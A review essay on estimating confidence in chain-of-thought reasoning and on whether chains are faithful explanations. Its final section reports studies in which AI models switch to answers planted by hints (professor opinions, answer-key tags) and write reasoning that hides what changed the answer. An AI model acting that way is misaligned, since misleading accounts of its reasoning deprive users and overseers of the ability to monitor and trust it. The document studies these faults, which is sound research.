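In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) use the steps of the chains as well as the answers to measure confidence. They combine the sampled chains into a graph, a network of nodes joined by links.

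1. Sample ten chains, each as a list of minimal steps.
2. Make a node for the question, for every step and for every distinct answer, and join the nodes of each chain in order.
3. Have a small language model find steps in different chains that mean the same thing, and link them in both directions.
4. Score each answer from the structure of the graph, and divide by the total score of all the answers.

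They propose three ways to do the scoring. The first, centrality, gives every node $v$ a score

$$K(v) = \alpha \sum_{j} A_{vj}\,K(j) + \beta$$

where $A_{vj}$ is 1 if node $j$ leads to $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is a base score for every node. With $\alpha$ set to 0.1, each further link reduces a node's influence to a tenth. An answer scores well if many nodes lead to it by short routes. Self-consistency is the simplest version of this, because it counts only the links that arrive directly at the answer.

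Path convergence counts the distinct routes from the question to each answer. Since the graph links equivalent steps, a route can begin in one chain and finish in another. Path weighting instead merges equivalent steps into one node, whose weight $w(v)$ is the number of steps merged, and scores a route $\pi$ by the product of its weights:

$$\text{conf}(a) = \frac{\sum_{\pi \to a}\prod_{v \in \pi} w(v)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_{\pi \to a'}\prod_{v \in \pi} w(v)}$$

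Zhang and colleagues tested two small open models, from the Llama and Gemma families, on three sets of mathematics, science and logic problems. Path weighting had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86, which was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than self-consistency. Calibration error also fell, for example from 0.216 to 0.155 with the Gemma model on the mathematics problems.

Path weighting doesn't fit well with the argument for it, however. Zhang and colleagues say that an answer with many diverse routes to it is more likely to be right, but the product of weights favors repetition. If the ten chains in the earlier example have five steps each and the six A chains have no steps in common, the A chains form six routes with a score of 1 each. If the four B chains are identical, they merge into one route with a score of $4^5$, or 1,024. B then gets a confidence above 0.99, although six of the ten chains reached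 A, each by a different route.

Real samples will rarely be this extreme. Zhang and colleagues justify the weights as a way to give isolated steps less influence, and the results suggest that shared steps were a good sign for these models and problems. But this reason for confidence differs from the one in their paper's title. It depends on the steps a model repeats being mostly right.

### The shape of a set of chains

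*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Confidence via Topological and Dirichlet Risk Analysis* (2025) treats each chain as a point in space and asks how closely the points cluster. The method, EDTR (Enhanced Dirichlet and Topology Risk), has five steps:

1. Sample five chains.
2. Convert each whole chain into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, using a standard sentence encoder.
3. Compute eight features of the five resulting points, and combine them into a risk score.
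4. Separately, feed the variance and entropy of each chain's token probabilities into a small neural network, which outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.
5. Combine the two parts in a logistic formula, with 60% of the weight on the features and 40% on the Dirichlet part.

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probabilities. Parameters of (2, 2) and (50, 50) both give each of two answers an expected probability of 0.5, but (50, 50) represents much more certainty that 0.5 is correct. EDTR computes the Dirichlet part of its confidence from the highest expected probability, the sum of the parameters and the sharpness of the distribution.

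A higher value on any of the eight features means more risk, despite some of their names:

| Feature | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 1 minus the average similarity between chains | 0.25 |
| Reasoning spread | Standard deviation of the distances between chains | 0.20 |
| Stability score | Share of chains outside any cluster, plus a term that shrinks as the number of clusters grows | 0.20 |
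| Complexity entropy | Standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean | 0.10 |
| Coherence score | How unevenly far the chains lie from their centre | 0.10 |
| Diversity penalty | Half the amount by which the average distance exceeds 1 | 0.05 |
| Outlier risk | Share of chains unusually far from the centre | 0.05 |
| Cluster quality | 1 minus a measure of how cleanly the chains fall into groups | 0.05 |

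The paper calls these features interpretable and claims that they make the confidence estimates explainable. They partly explain the score, since a user can see that it fell because one chain was far from the rest. But they describe the spread of the samples and don't use the final answers. Five chains that differ only in one plus or minus sign would lie close together but could give different answers, and five correct solutions that use different methods might lie far apart. So the features can't explain why an answer is right, and they don't describe how the model produced it.

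Some of the features don't track agreement. The stability score is 1/2 if all five chains form one cluster and falls to 1/3 if they split into two. Cluster quality also improves when the groups are well separated, so on these two features, a clean division between chains for A and chains for B looks safer than a single group. The similarity and spread features may offset this, but a user who reads the features one by one would find them confusing.

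The results are also less convincing than the paper suggests. Averaged over three models, EDTR had a calibration error of 0.259, 38% lower than the best rival's 0.420 (the paper says about 41%). One of the three rival methods had a better Brier score than EDTR with every model. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the paper reports 100% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.432, which implies an average confidence of only about 57%. None of the rivals was a simple vote, so the comparison doesn't show that the geometry adds anything to counting answers. The paper concedes that a tight cluster can't guarantee correctness.

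### The cost in samples

All these methods multiply the computation needed for an answer by the number of chains. Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 chains gave most of the gain in accuracy, but chains were short then, and a reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens per chain.

The graph method needs fewer chains than self-consistency but requires extra queries to match their steps. With the Llama model on mathematics problems, path weighting reached an AUROC of 0.791 with three chains, almost the same as self-consistency with ten. If each chain has five steps, comparing every pair would take 15 extra queries for three chains and 225 for ten.

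Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured the trade-off for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They compared votes with stated confidence, which they averaged over the samples that gave the winning answer, and with an equal mix of the two. These are the average AUROC values:

| Subject | Stated, 1 sample | Vote, 2 samples | Vote, 8 samples | Stated, 8 samples | Mix, 2 samples |
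|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Other STEM subjects | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples beat using either signal alone over eight. One likely reason is that two samples can only agree or disagree, and stated confidence helps rank the answers within each of those groups. For anyone paying for long chains, this is a strong argument against relying on agreement alone.

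Another way to save computation is to stop sampling once the answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated such a rule on sets of 50 samples and found that it needed about 20 on average, with no increase in errors. Agreement can therefore help decide when to stop, even where it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

### Chains that share a mistake

Ten chains from one model are statistically independent, because drawing one doesn't affect the next, but they all come from the same trained network. They can therefore all repeat a falsehood the model has learned, or follow a hint in the prompt that none of them mentions. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, more sampling only brings the confidence in that answer closer to 0.9.

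In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's default answer. On two sets of short factual questions, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy distinguished the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors its AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54, around chance or worse. Such a low AUROC is almost inevitable because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers have higher entropy.

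Answers with high agreement can also often be wrong on harder questions. Ding analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are now old. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. These prompts didn't ask for a chain of thought. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, asking for one reduced the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the smaller model's majority answer had the same content as before on only 35% of them.

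The case for voting assumes that wrong chains give different answers, and Althoubi's main experiment tests this. It uses Qwen3, an open model family that can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the result. Althoubi drew eight samples per question and measured how often two wrong samples gave the same answer. For example, if five samples are wrong and only three of those agree, 3 of the 10 possible pairs match, which gives 0.3. Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons, which tested two model sizes on five datasets. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems.

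Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The proportion of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Voting therefore still improves accuracy, but when a reasoning model is wrong, agreement among its chains is weaker evidence than it would be without reasoning. Althoubi tried weighting the votes by confidence in 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, and none was significantly better than a plain vote. The weights didn't include entailment scores, but the result is consistent with how little those scores added for Becker and Soatto.

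A second model might supply the independence that repeated samples lack. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for a larger Llama model, and that adding evidence from the second model's hidden states improved detection of such errors. Ding, however, found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed the same 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. The two measures differ, since Ding looked only at questions that both models had failed, and 14 questions is a small sample. Still, models from different companies can share mistakes, so agreement between them isn't fully independent support either.

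## The view that confidence in each step shows where reasoning is weak

Agreement among chains gives one number for the answer, based on many runs of the model. Supporters of the third view want a score for each step of the chain being read. Suppose a chain has three steps with confidences of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.95. A reader with little time can go straight to step 2, whereas a single confidence of 0.7 for the whole answer would not show where to look.

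Confidence in each step would make a chain more useful as an explanation of why its answer is right only if the steps with low confidence tend to be the wrong ones. They may not be, because a model can have low confidence at a step that has several good continuations, and it can write a false step with near certainty.

Testing whether low confidence marks the faulty step requires steps that someone has labeled right or wrong. Most researchers have instead combined the step scores into one number and checked whether it separates right final answers from wrong ones. A method can pass that test and still fail to locate mistakes. If every wrong chain had its mistake in step 2 and its lowest confidence in step 5, the scores could predict wrong answers perfectly, but the lowest score would never mark the mistake. A right final answer also doesn't show that every step was right, because models sometimes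 reach a right answer through a wrong step, as Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues point out in *Reasoning with Confidence* (2025).

### Judges and keywords

A user who can see only the text can have a second model judge each step. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) samples several lines of reasoning from the judge, each ending in a verdict on the step, and estimates the entropy of the verdicts. The entropy measures the judge's uncertainty about the step, which may be high even when the model that wrote the step had high confidence in it.

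CoT-UQ, short for chain-of-thought enhanced uncertainty quantification, uses the writer's own token probabilities. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, wanted to leave out the many tokens in a chain that carry little meaning. Their method has four stages:

1. Have the model write numbered steps and a final answer.
2. Have it pick out the keywords in each step, or none if the step adds nothing.
3. Have it rate each keyword's importance to the answer from 1 to 10.
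4. Average the probabilities of the keywords, weighted by importance.

If keyword $w_j$ has importance $t_j$ and probability $p(w_j)$, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{\sum_j t_j\,p(w_j)}{\sum_j t_j}$$

In one example, the question is which of two films, *In Search of the Second Amendment* or *Without the King*, involved a country farther east. The model placed the first in France and the second in Spain, and chose the first with a probability of 1.00. The right answer is the second. These are the keywords, with the repeated film title counted once:

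| Keyword | Importance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In Search of the Second Amendment | 5 | 0.966 |
| France | 10 | 0.066 |
| Without the King | 5 | 1.000 |
| Spain | 10 | 0.073 |
| located further east | 7 | 0.444 |

The weighted average is 0.387, a much more sensible confidence than 1.00. France does lie east of Spain, so at least one of the two countries must be wrong. The countries have by far the lowest probabilities, so in this case a reader can use the scores to find the error. But "located further east" also has a fairly low probability even though that step is true, perhaps because the model could have worded it in several other ways.

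Zhang and Zhang tested two Llama models, with 8 and 13 billion parameters, on about 14,500 questions from five datasets. Some questions required combining facts and others were mathematical word problems. Using the chain raised the AUROC of existing estimators by about 0.059 on average. The largest gain was from 0.513 to 0.681. No AUROC in the main comparison was above 0.70, so the scores were still weak predictors of whether even the final answer was correct.

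Another version of the method showed the model its own steps or keywords before asking whether its answer was right. Keywords worked best for factual questions. For mathematics, whole steps worked better, and keywords sometimes did worse than showing the answer alone. The reported averages use whichever of the two suited each type of task, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is.

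One example in the CoT-UQ paper resembles what we would expect if the third view were right. A man earning $20,000 a month gets a 5% raise and a bonus of half a month's salary, and the question is how much he will make in a year. The model added one month's salary to the bonus and answered $31,500 instead of $262,500. Given only this answer, the model assigned it high confidence (the paper reports both 80% and 100%). Given the steps as well, it assigned 10% and identified the confusion between monthly and annual salary. However, this example is hand-picked, and all the statistics for CoT-UQ concern final answers.

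### Dips in token confidence

DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Deep Think with Confidence*, needs the probabilities of the leading candidates at each position, not just of the token the model chose. If $P_i(1), \dots, P_i(k)$ are the probabilities of the $k$ likeliest tokens at position $i$, the token confidence is

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

When $k = 2$ and the two candidates have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the token confidence is (0.01 + 4.61)/2, or about 2.31. If both have probabilities of 0.5, it is 0.69. A higher value means more certainty, even though the measure is an average of negative logarithms. This is because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the others become very unlikely and their logarithms dominate the average. Token confidence can rank chains, but its calibration can't be measured because its values aren't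 confined to the range from 0 to 1.

Fu and colleagues argue that averaging confidence over a whole chain of thought can hide a breakdown at one point. They average token confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and score the chain by its lowest window or by the average of its lowest tenth of windows. Another version uses only the last 2,048 tokens. They discard chains with low scores before a vote, or stop a chain as soon as confidence in its current window falls below a threshold.

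On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, a plain vote among 512 chains from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was right 97.0% of the time. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings, and weighting their votes by confidence, raised this to 99.9%. Stopping weak chains early cut the number of tokens by up to 84.7% with little or no loss of accuracy on that competition. On another competition, HMMT, the filter lowered the same model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues describe high confidence in incorrect chains as a key limitation.

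They didn't compare the dips with labelled errors, and a window of 2,048 tokens can contain dozens of steps. They suggest that confidence falls sharply around words like "wait" and "think again", and that these interruptions lead to later errors.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined both the score and this interpretation. The data were 8,000 chains from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the test was whether DeepConf's lowest window could separate right chains from wrong ones for the same problem:

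| Way of ranking chains | AUROC on MATH500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring shorter chains did as well or better, and once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was no better than chance. Length affects the score because a longer chain has more windows, so its lowest one tends to be lower by chance alone. As individual MATH500 chains grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, their lowest window fell by 0.74, compared with only 0.15 in copies with the same token confidences in random order. The drop was larger in the real chains because token confidence drifts slowly, and a long window doesn't average the drift away. Many chains were also shorter than one window, including 75% of those with an answer on GSM8K, and for these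 the "lowest window" is just the average of the whole chain.

Confidence dropped by about one standard deviation at words like "Wait" and recovered within about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong chains, though wrong chains had slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on MATH500). The lowest point of a chain might therefore come after a mistake, where the model was reconsidering it.

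Fu and colleagues used models with 8 to 120 billion parameters and much harder problems, so length may not account for their gains. Still, Althoubi found that weighting votes by confidence did not improve on a plain vote, which is another reason not to expect those gains everywhere.

### Following attention back from the answer

Someone who can run the model also has its attention weights. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* uses these to find the parts of the reasoning that the answer depends on. The method, UQAC, has four stages:

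1. Start from the tokens of the answer and find the earlier tokens, at most three, that they give the most attention.
2. Repeat from those tokens until the trail reaches the question.
3. Of all the tokens found, keep the ten or fewer that are most similar to the answer.
4. Swap the kept tokens one at a time for alternatives to which the model gave a probability above 1%, and add up the probabilities of the resulting versions.

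The total approximates the sum over all chains, without sampling any new ones. It is meant to correct the inflated probability that an answer has right after its own chain. These are averages over nine open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

| Method | GSM8K: AUROC / calibration error | MATH: AUROC / calibration error | BBH: AUROC / calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.609 / 0.494 | 0.742 / 0.481 | 0.650 / 0.446 |
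| UQAC | 0.613 / 0.336 | 0.695 / 0.258 | 0.667 / 0.242 |
| Vote among five samples | 0.664 / 0.289 | 0.795 / 0.158 | 0.795 / 0.316 |

MATH is a set of competition problems, and BBH mixes logic, mathematics and common sense. The test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a calibration error near 0.5 means the models gave almost every answer a probability near 1. UQAC reduced that error considerably, but it was hardly any better than those probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on MATH it was worse.

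The paper does not test whether the trail of tokens leads to faulty steps or whether changing those tokens would change the answer, though the trail looks like an explanation because it picks out the parts of the chain behind the answer. The paper's scores are all for final answers, and following attention contributed little to them. On three small models, choosing tokens by similarity alone lowered the average AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

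### Carrying doubt forward

A model that makes an early mistake can be very confident in the steps that follow from it. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, therefore update a running confidence at every step. Let $q_i$ be the score of step $i$, which averages the probabilities of tokens closely related to the previous step. The running confidence $p_i$ starts at $p_1 = q_1$ and then follows

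$$p_i = \delta q_i + (1-\delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

where $\delta$ is the weight of the newest step. With $\delta = 0.5$ and the step scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.95, the running values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.775. The final confidence is 0.775 rather than 0.95, so the doubt in step 2 still counts.

A doubtful step doesn't count for long, however. If the chain continued with more steps at 0.95, the gap between the running confidence and 0.95 would halve each time. After five confident steps instead of one, the result would be about 0.94, and the doubtful step would have almost no effect. In mathematics, a wrong second step usually invalidates everything that depends on it, however many confident steps follow. With a smaller $\delta$, the effect of any one step lasts longer but is weaker. Mao and Venkat found that values between 0.2 and 0.6 usually worked best.

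With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method had a calibration error of 0.036 on mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, compared with 0.101 for UQAC, the next best method. It also had the lowest error on a set of questions about cause and effect. With a Gemma model, it was best on mathematics but slightly worse than UQAC on cause and effect. They report no AUROC and no comparison with labelled steps. The third view is about finding the weak steps, and a reader who sees only the final value of 0.775 can't tell which step caused it.

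An earlier method treats the step scores as a signal and checks its shape. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025), in *Temporalizing Confidence*, use signal temporal logic, which engineers developed to state and check requirements on quantities that change over time. They try three rules separately:

- Confidence must rise above a threshold at some point.
- Confidence must never drop by more than a set amount from one step to the next.
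- Confidence must never change by more than a set amount in either direction.

The score is the margin by which the chain satisfies the rule, or zero if it breaks the rule. Under the first rule, with a threshold of 0.8, the same three steps score 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15, and the doubtful step has no effect. Under the second, with a permitted drop of 0.1, they score 0 because confidence fell by 0.6 between steps 1 and 2.

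Researchers can also smooth the confidence scores before applying a rule. One way is to cap each step's score at the lowest earlier score plus a small margin. With a margin of 0.1, the scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.95 become 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. This preserves an early drop in confidence much better than a running average does.

They tested the rules with Qwen-7B, an older open model, on 432 Gaokao questions and two rewritten versions of each. When the model rated its answer once, the calibration error was 0.692. The first rule with one kind of smoothing reduced it to 0.077. Histogram binning, a standard correction that replaces each confidence score with the past accuracy of answers with similar scores, reduced it to 0.095. Both methods needed separate data for tuning.

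The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Confidence can't exceed 1, so an overconfident model with a calibration error of 0.692 is right at most about 31% of the time. If writing out steps left accuracy about the same, giving every answer a confidence of 0.31 would produce a Brier score of about 0.21, compared with 0.218 for the best temporal rule. Margins above a high threshold are small, and low confidence values get better Brier scores when a model is usually wrong.

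The second and third rules could in principle locate a fault, since a violation occurs between two particular steps. Mao and colleagues scored only final answers, though. The rules also treat a sudden drop in confidence as bad reasoning, but such a drop may well occur when a model detects its own mistake.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect a particular property. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) cites earlier findings that a model's internal state after reading a statement strongly predicts whether the statement is correct. If the same holds for reasoning steps, a probe might detect a false step even when its tokens have high probabilities.

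Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on labelled steps. They took worked solutions from GSM8K and from StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, and had GPT-4o write a false version of a step. A Llama model then read the question, the earlier steps and either the true or the false version. Chen, Hu and Hong trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention in each layer. The best probes correctly classified up to 85% of the steps as true or false.

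This evidence concerns steps, not just answers, but it has two weaknesses. The false steps came from GPT-4o and the true ones from the datasets, so a probe could learn to recognize differences in style. More importantly, the Llama model was given mistakes that GPT-4o had written deliberately. Its own mistakes are steps that it gave a high enough probability to generate, so they may be harder to detect.

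Chen and colleagues combined the best heads into one confidence predictor. It was well calibrated, with errors between 0.018 and 0.037 on four datasets, but those tests used answers without a chain of thought. They also used the predictor to choose among candidate steps while a model was writing. For three Llama 2 models, this gave an average accuracy across five datasets that was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than with voting. When they chose among the candidates at random instead, accuracy on one dataset fell from 55.7% to 51.6%. The predictor therefore helps to pick better steps, but final accuracy doesn't measure how often it identified the faulty one.

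Ni and colleagues ran the strongest test of the third view, using mistakes that the models had made themselves. They adapted uncertainty heads, which *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) introduced for checking factual claims. An uncertainty head is a small neural network, here with fewer than 10 million parameters, attached to a language model whose weights stay fixed. For each token in a step, the head receives the model's attention to the preceding one to three tokens and its scores for the top candidates for that token. It processes these inputs, averages the results over the step, and estimates how likely the step is to be wrong.

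To provide training data for the heads, each model wrote three chains for each of 10,800 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, then marked every step as right or wrong, with access to the correct final answer. In a second version, each model marked its own chains.

They then tested whether the heads could detect wrong steps in new chains, again with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. They checked the judge against human labels, and it agreed with 95% of 17,067 labels in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions marked step by step, and with 87% to 99% of about 1,000 labels on other tasks. These figures are reassuring, but if most steps are right, a judge could miss many wrong ones and still agree with people most of the time.

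The heads matched or beat process reward models up to 810 times their size. Process reward models are separate language models trained to grade reasoning step by step. The heads also worked on planning problems and general-knowledge questions, though they were trained only on mathematics. This is good evidence that a model's internal signals can locate faulty steps. However, DeepSeek-R1 labeled both the training and the test data, which may explain part of the advantage, because a head trained on its labels can learn its grading tendencies.

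It is less clear that the heads measure the model's own uncertainty. They are trained on verdicts about whether a step is right, so they predict those verdicts. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, call them probes instead, which avoids implying that they measure uncertainty. *ReProbe*, an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where some of the researchers work, describes the probe's output as the probability that the current step is correct.

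That probability shows a reader which step to check first, as expected under the third view. But it doesn't explain why that step is doubtful, and it rates only the written argument, which may not be how the model reached its answer.

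## The view that a chain of thought is not an explanation until tested

The fourth view starts from that last possibility. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought doesn't explain a model's behaviour unless someone has verified it by other means. They first circulated the paper in July 2025 and revised it in November 2026. They recommend using chains to communicate with people and for monitoring, which means reading a model's chains for signs of misbehaviour, but they object to treating an untested chain as evidence of how the model works.

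In this view, an explanation is an account of why and how the model produced its output. To count as one, a chain of thought must identify the important causes and correctly describe how they led to the answer, though it doesn't have to describe everything that happened in the network.

### The four requirements

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements, which they call desiderata:

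- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference to the answer. Suppose a chain explains that √144 = 12 with the step "144 = 12 × 12". If someone deletes the step and the model still answers 12, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the reasoning and not from something else. The perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm is 30 cm. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy it as its last step and answer 32, without mentioning where the line came from.
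- Completeness: the chain discloses every critical cause. If a model picks option B because B was right in all the worked examples, a chain that only discusses the merits of B is incomplete.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law. A chain that calculates the triangle's longest side as 16 cm and then adds 13 cm is unsound.

Soundness fits badly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues write that it isn't a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly, but they also describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. Someone debugging a model needs an accurate record of its reasoning even when that reasoning is bad. Soundness matters more for explaining why an answer is right.

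The deletion test for relevance can also mislead. Models often have several internal routes to the same answer, so another may take over if one is blocked. The model might therefore have used the step "144 = 12 × 12" and still answer 12 without it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also make an unused step seem relevant. An edited chain is text the model would probably not have written, so the answer may change only because the input is odd.

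### Three ways a chain can fail

They sort the known cases of unfaithful chains into three types:

| Failure | What happens | How to detect it | What the chain is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalizing a biased answer | Something in the prompt decides the answer, and the chain argues for it on other grounds | Change the prompt and see whether the answer changes | Little, because it describes the wrong decision process |
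| Silent error correction | The chain contains a mistake, but later steps use the right value without comment | Read the steps for inconsistencies | The answer is right, though the written route to it may be wrong |
| Latent shortcut | The model gets the answer by a route the chain leaves out, such as a memorized pattern | Examine the model's internal activity | It can be useful once someone has validated it |

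The best-known example of the first failure comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023), who reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, two early models, then often chose the option in that position on a new question. Accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%, and the chains of thought gave reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

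Confidence in each step is better suited to catching silent error correction than the other failures, because the mistake appears in the text. In the triangle chain, for example, a side of 16 cm becomes 13 cm.

Barez and colleagues give two less clear-cut examples of latent shortcuts. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59 by describing a method it hadn't used, but they count the explanation as incomplete rather than false. In the other, models made nonsensical leaps on hard competition problems and still gave the correct solution. A careful reader could notice such a leap without access to the model's internals.

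Barez and colleagues think the main cause is how language models compute. A model does many things in parallel, whereas a chain is a single line of text. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model might simultaneously recall the answer, recognize 24 from the eight times table and work out the division. A chain usually describes only one of these. Most of the evidence for this account comes from small models.

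### How many papers rely on untested chains

Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv, from April 2024 to June 2025, to find out how often researchers take chains at face value. Each paper had at least eight pages and mentioned chain of thought in its abstract. GPT-4o read up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each paper, including the abstract and the passages around words such as "interpretability", and assigned the paper to one of five levels. The level depended on which of the paper's claims would be false if chains did not reflect the model's computation.

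If the chains were unfaithful, part of the method would fail in 18.6% of the papers and a safety or deployment argument would fail in another 3.1%, for a total of 21.7%. A further 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations but did not base any method or argument on them. The share that relied on faithful chains was 40% in medical AI (14 of 35 papers), 38% in autonomous systems (14 of 37) and 23% in law and finance (3 of 13). Barez and colleagues had reported 244 papers out of 1,000 in the version they circulated in 2025.

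The 21.7% is probably too high. Barez and colleagues also classified 100 of the papers by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. For 10 of them, GPT-4o had chosen one of the top two levels and the human annotator had not. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, as it did in the full set, the annotator rejected nearly half. Most of those 10 papers used chains within a method, for instance as a training signal, but didn't claim that chains explain anything. GPT-4o was also instructed to count rewarding or verifying individual steps as relying on faithfulness. That seems wrong, because a checker can find a mistake in an argument whether or not the argument describes how the model got its answer.

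### Tests with planted hints

Most of the evidence for unfaithful chains comes from experiments with hints, which usually work like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. The hint might be a professor's opinion, or a tag that looks like part of an answer key.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
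4. Count how many of those chains acknowledge the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint and two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, so in most cases the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

These percentages depend heavily on experimental design. A study by Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions and found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young suggests three reasons for the gap from 39%: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The other models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had almost no relationship to model size. Models most often acknowledged hints that implied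 cheating, such as unauthorized access to the answer key (79.4%). When the hint was that the model had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was only 35.5%.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young's companion study, shows that the result also depends on how the chains are classified. When the hint was the professor's opinion, a method that began with a keyword search found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found it in 53.9%. Many chains mentioned the professor but then claimed to reach the same answer independently, which the keyword search counted as acknowledgement and the judge did not. The judge's reading seems more accurate, because the model had given a different answer without the hint.

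Users who can't see the chain are less likely to find out about a hint that changed the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search to look for mentions of the hint in 10,506 such cases. In 55.4% of them the chain mentioned the hint but the final response didn't, and in 11.8% neither did, so someone reading only the response would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time.

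A hint can leave traces in a chain of thought that doesn't mention it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that biased chains often contain correct reasoning towards the right answer and then switch to the biased one. This was less common when the bias was in an image.

Planted hints are artificial, and unfaithful chains seem much rarer without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for some models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. This test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a hidden cause that affected both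 answers consistently.

### Can a chain be faithful without mentioning the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that the hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful chains from incomplete ones. Any few-sentence description of a network's computation has to leave things out, and a chain that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately.

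The researchers first ran the standard test on three small models, using three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer-key tag, and black squares that marked the hinted option. That test classified at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. They then ran two other tests on the same chains to see whether the answer changed. One replaced the whole chain with three dots, and the other trained the model to forget individual steps. The three-dot test classified more than 20% of the chains as faithful in many settings, and up to 60% in one. For one of the Llama models, the forgetting test classified at least half of the chains that could be tested as faithful.

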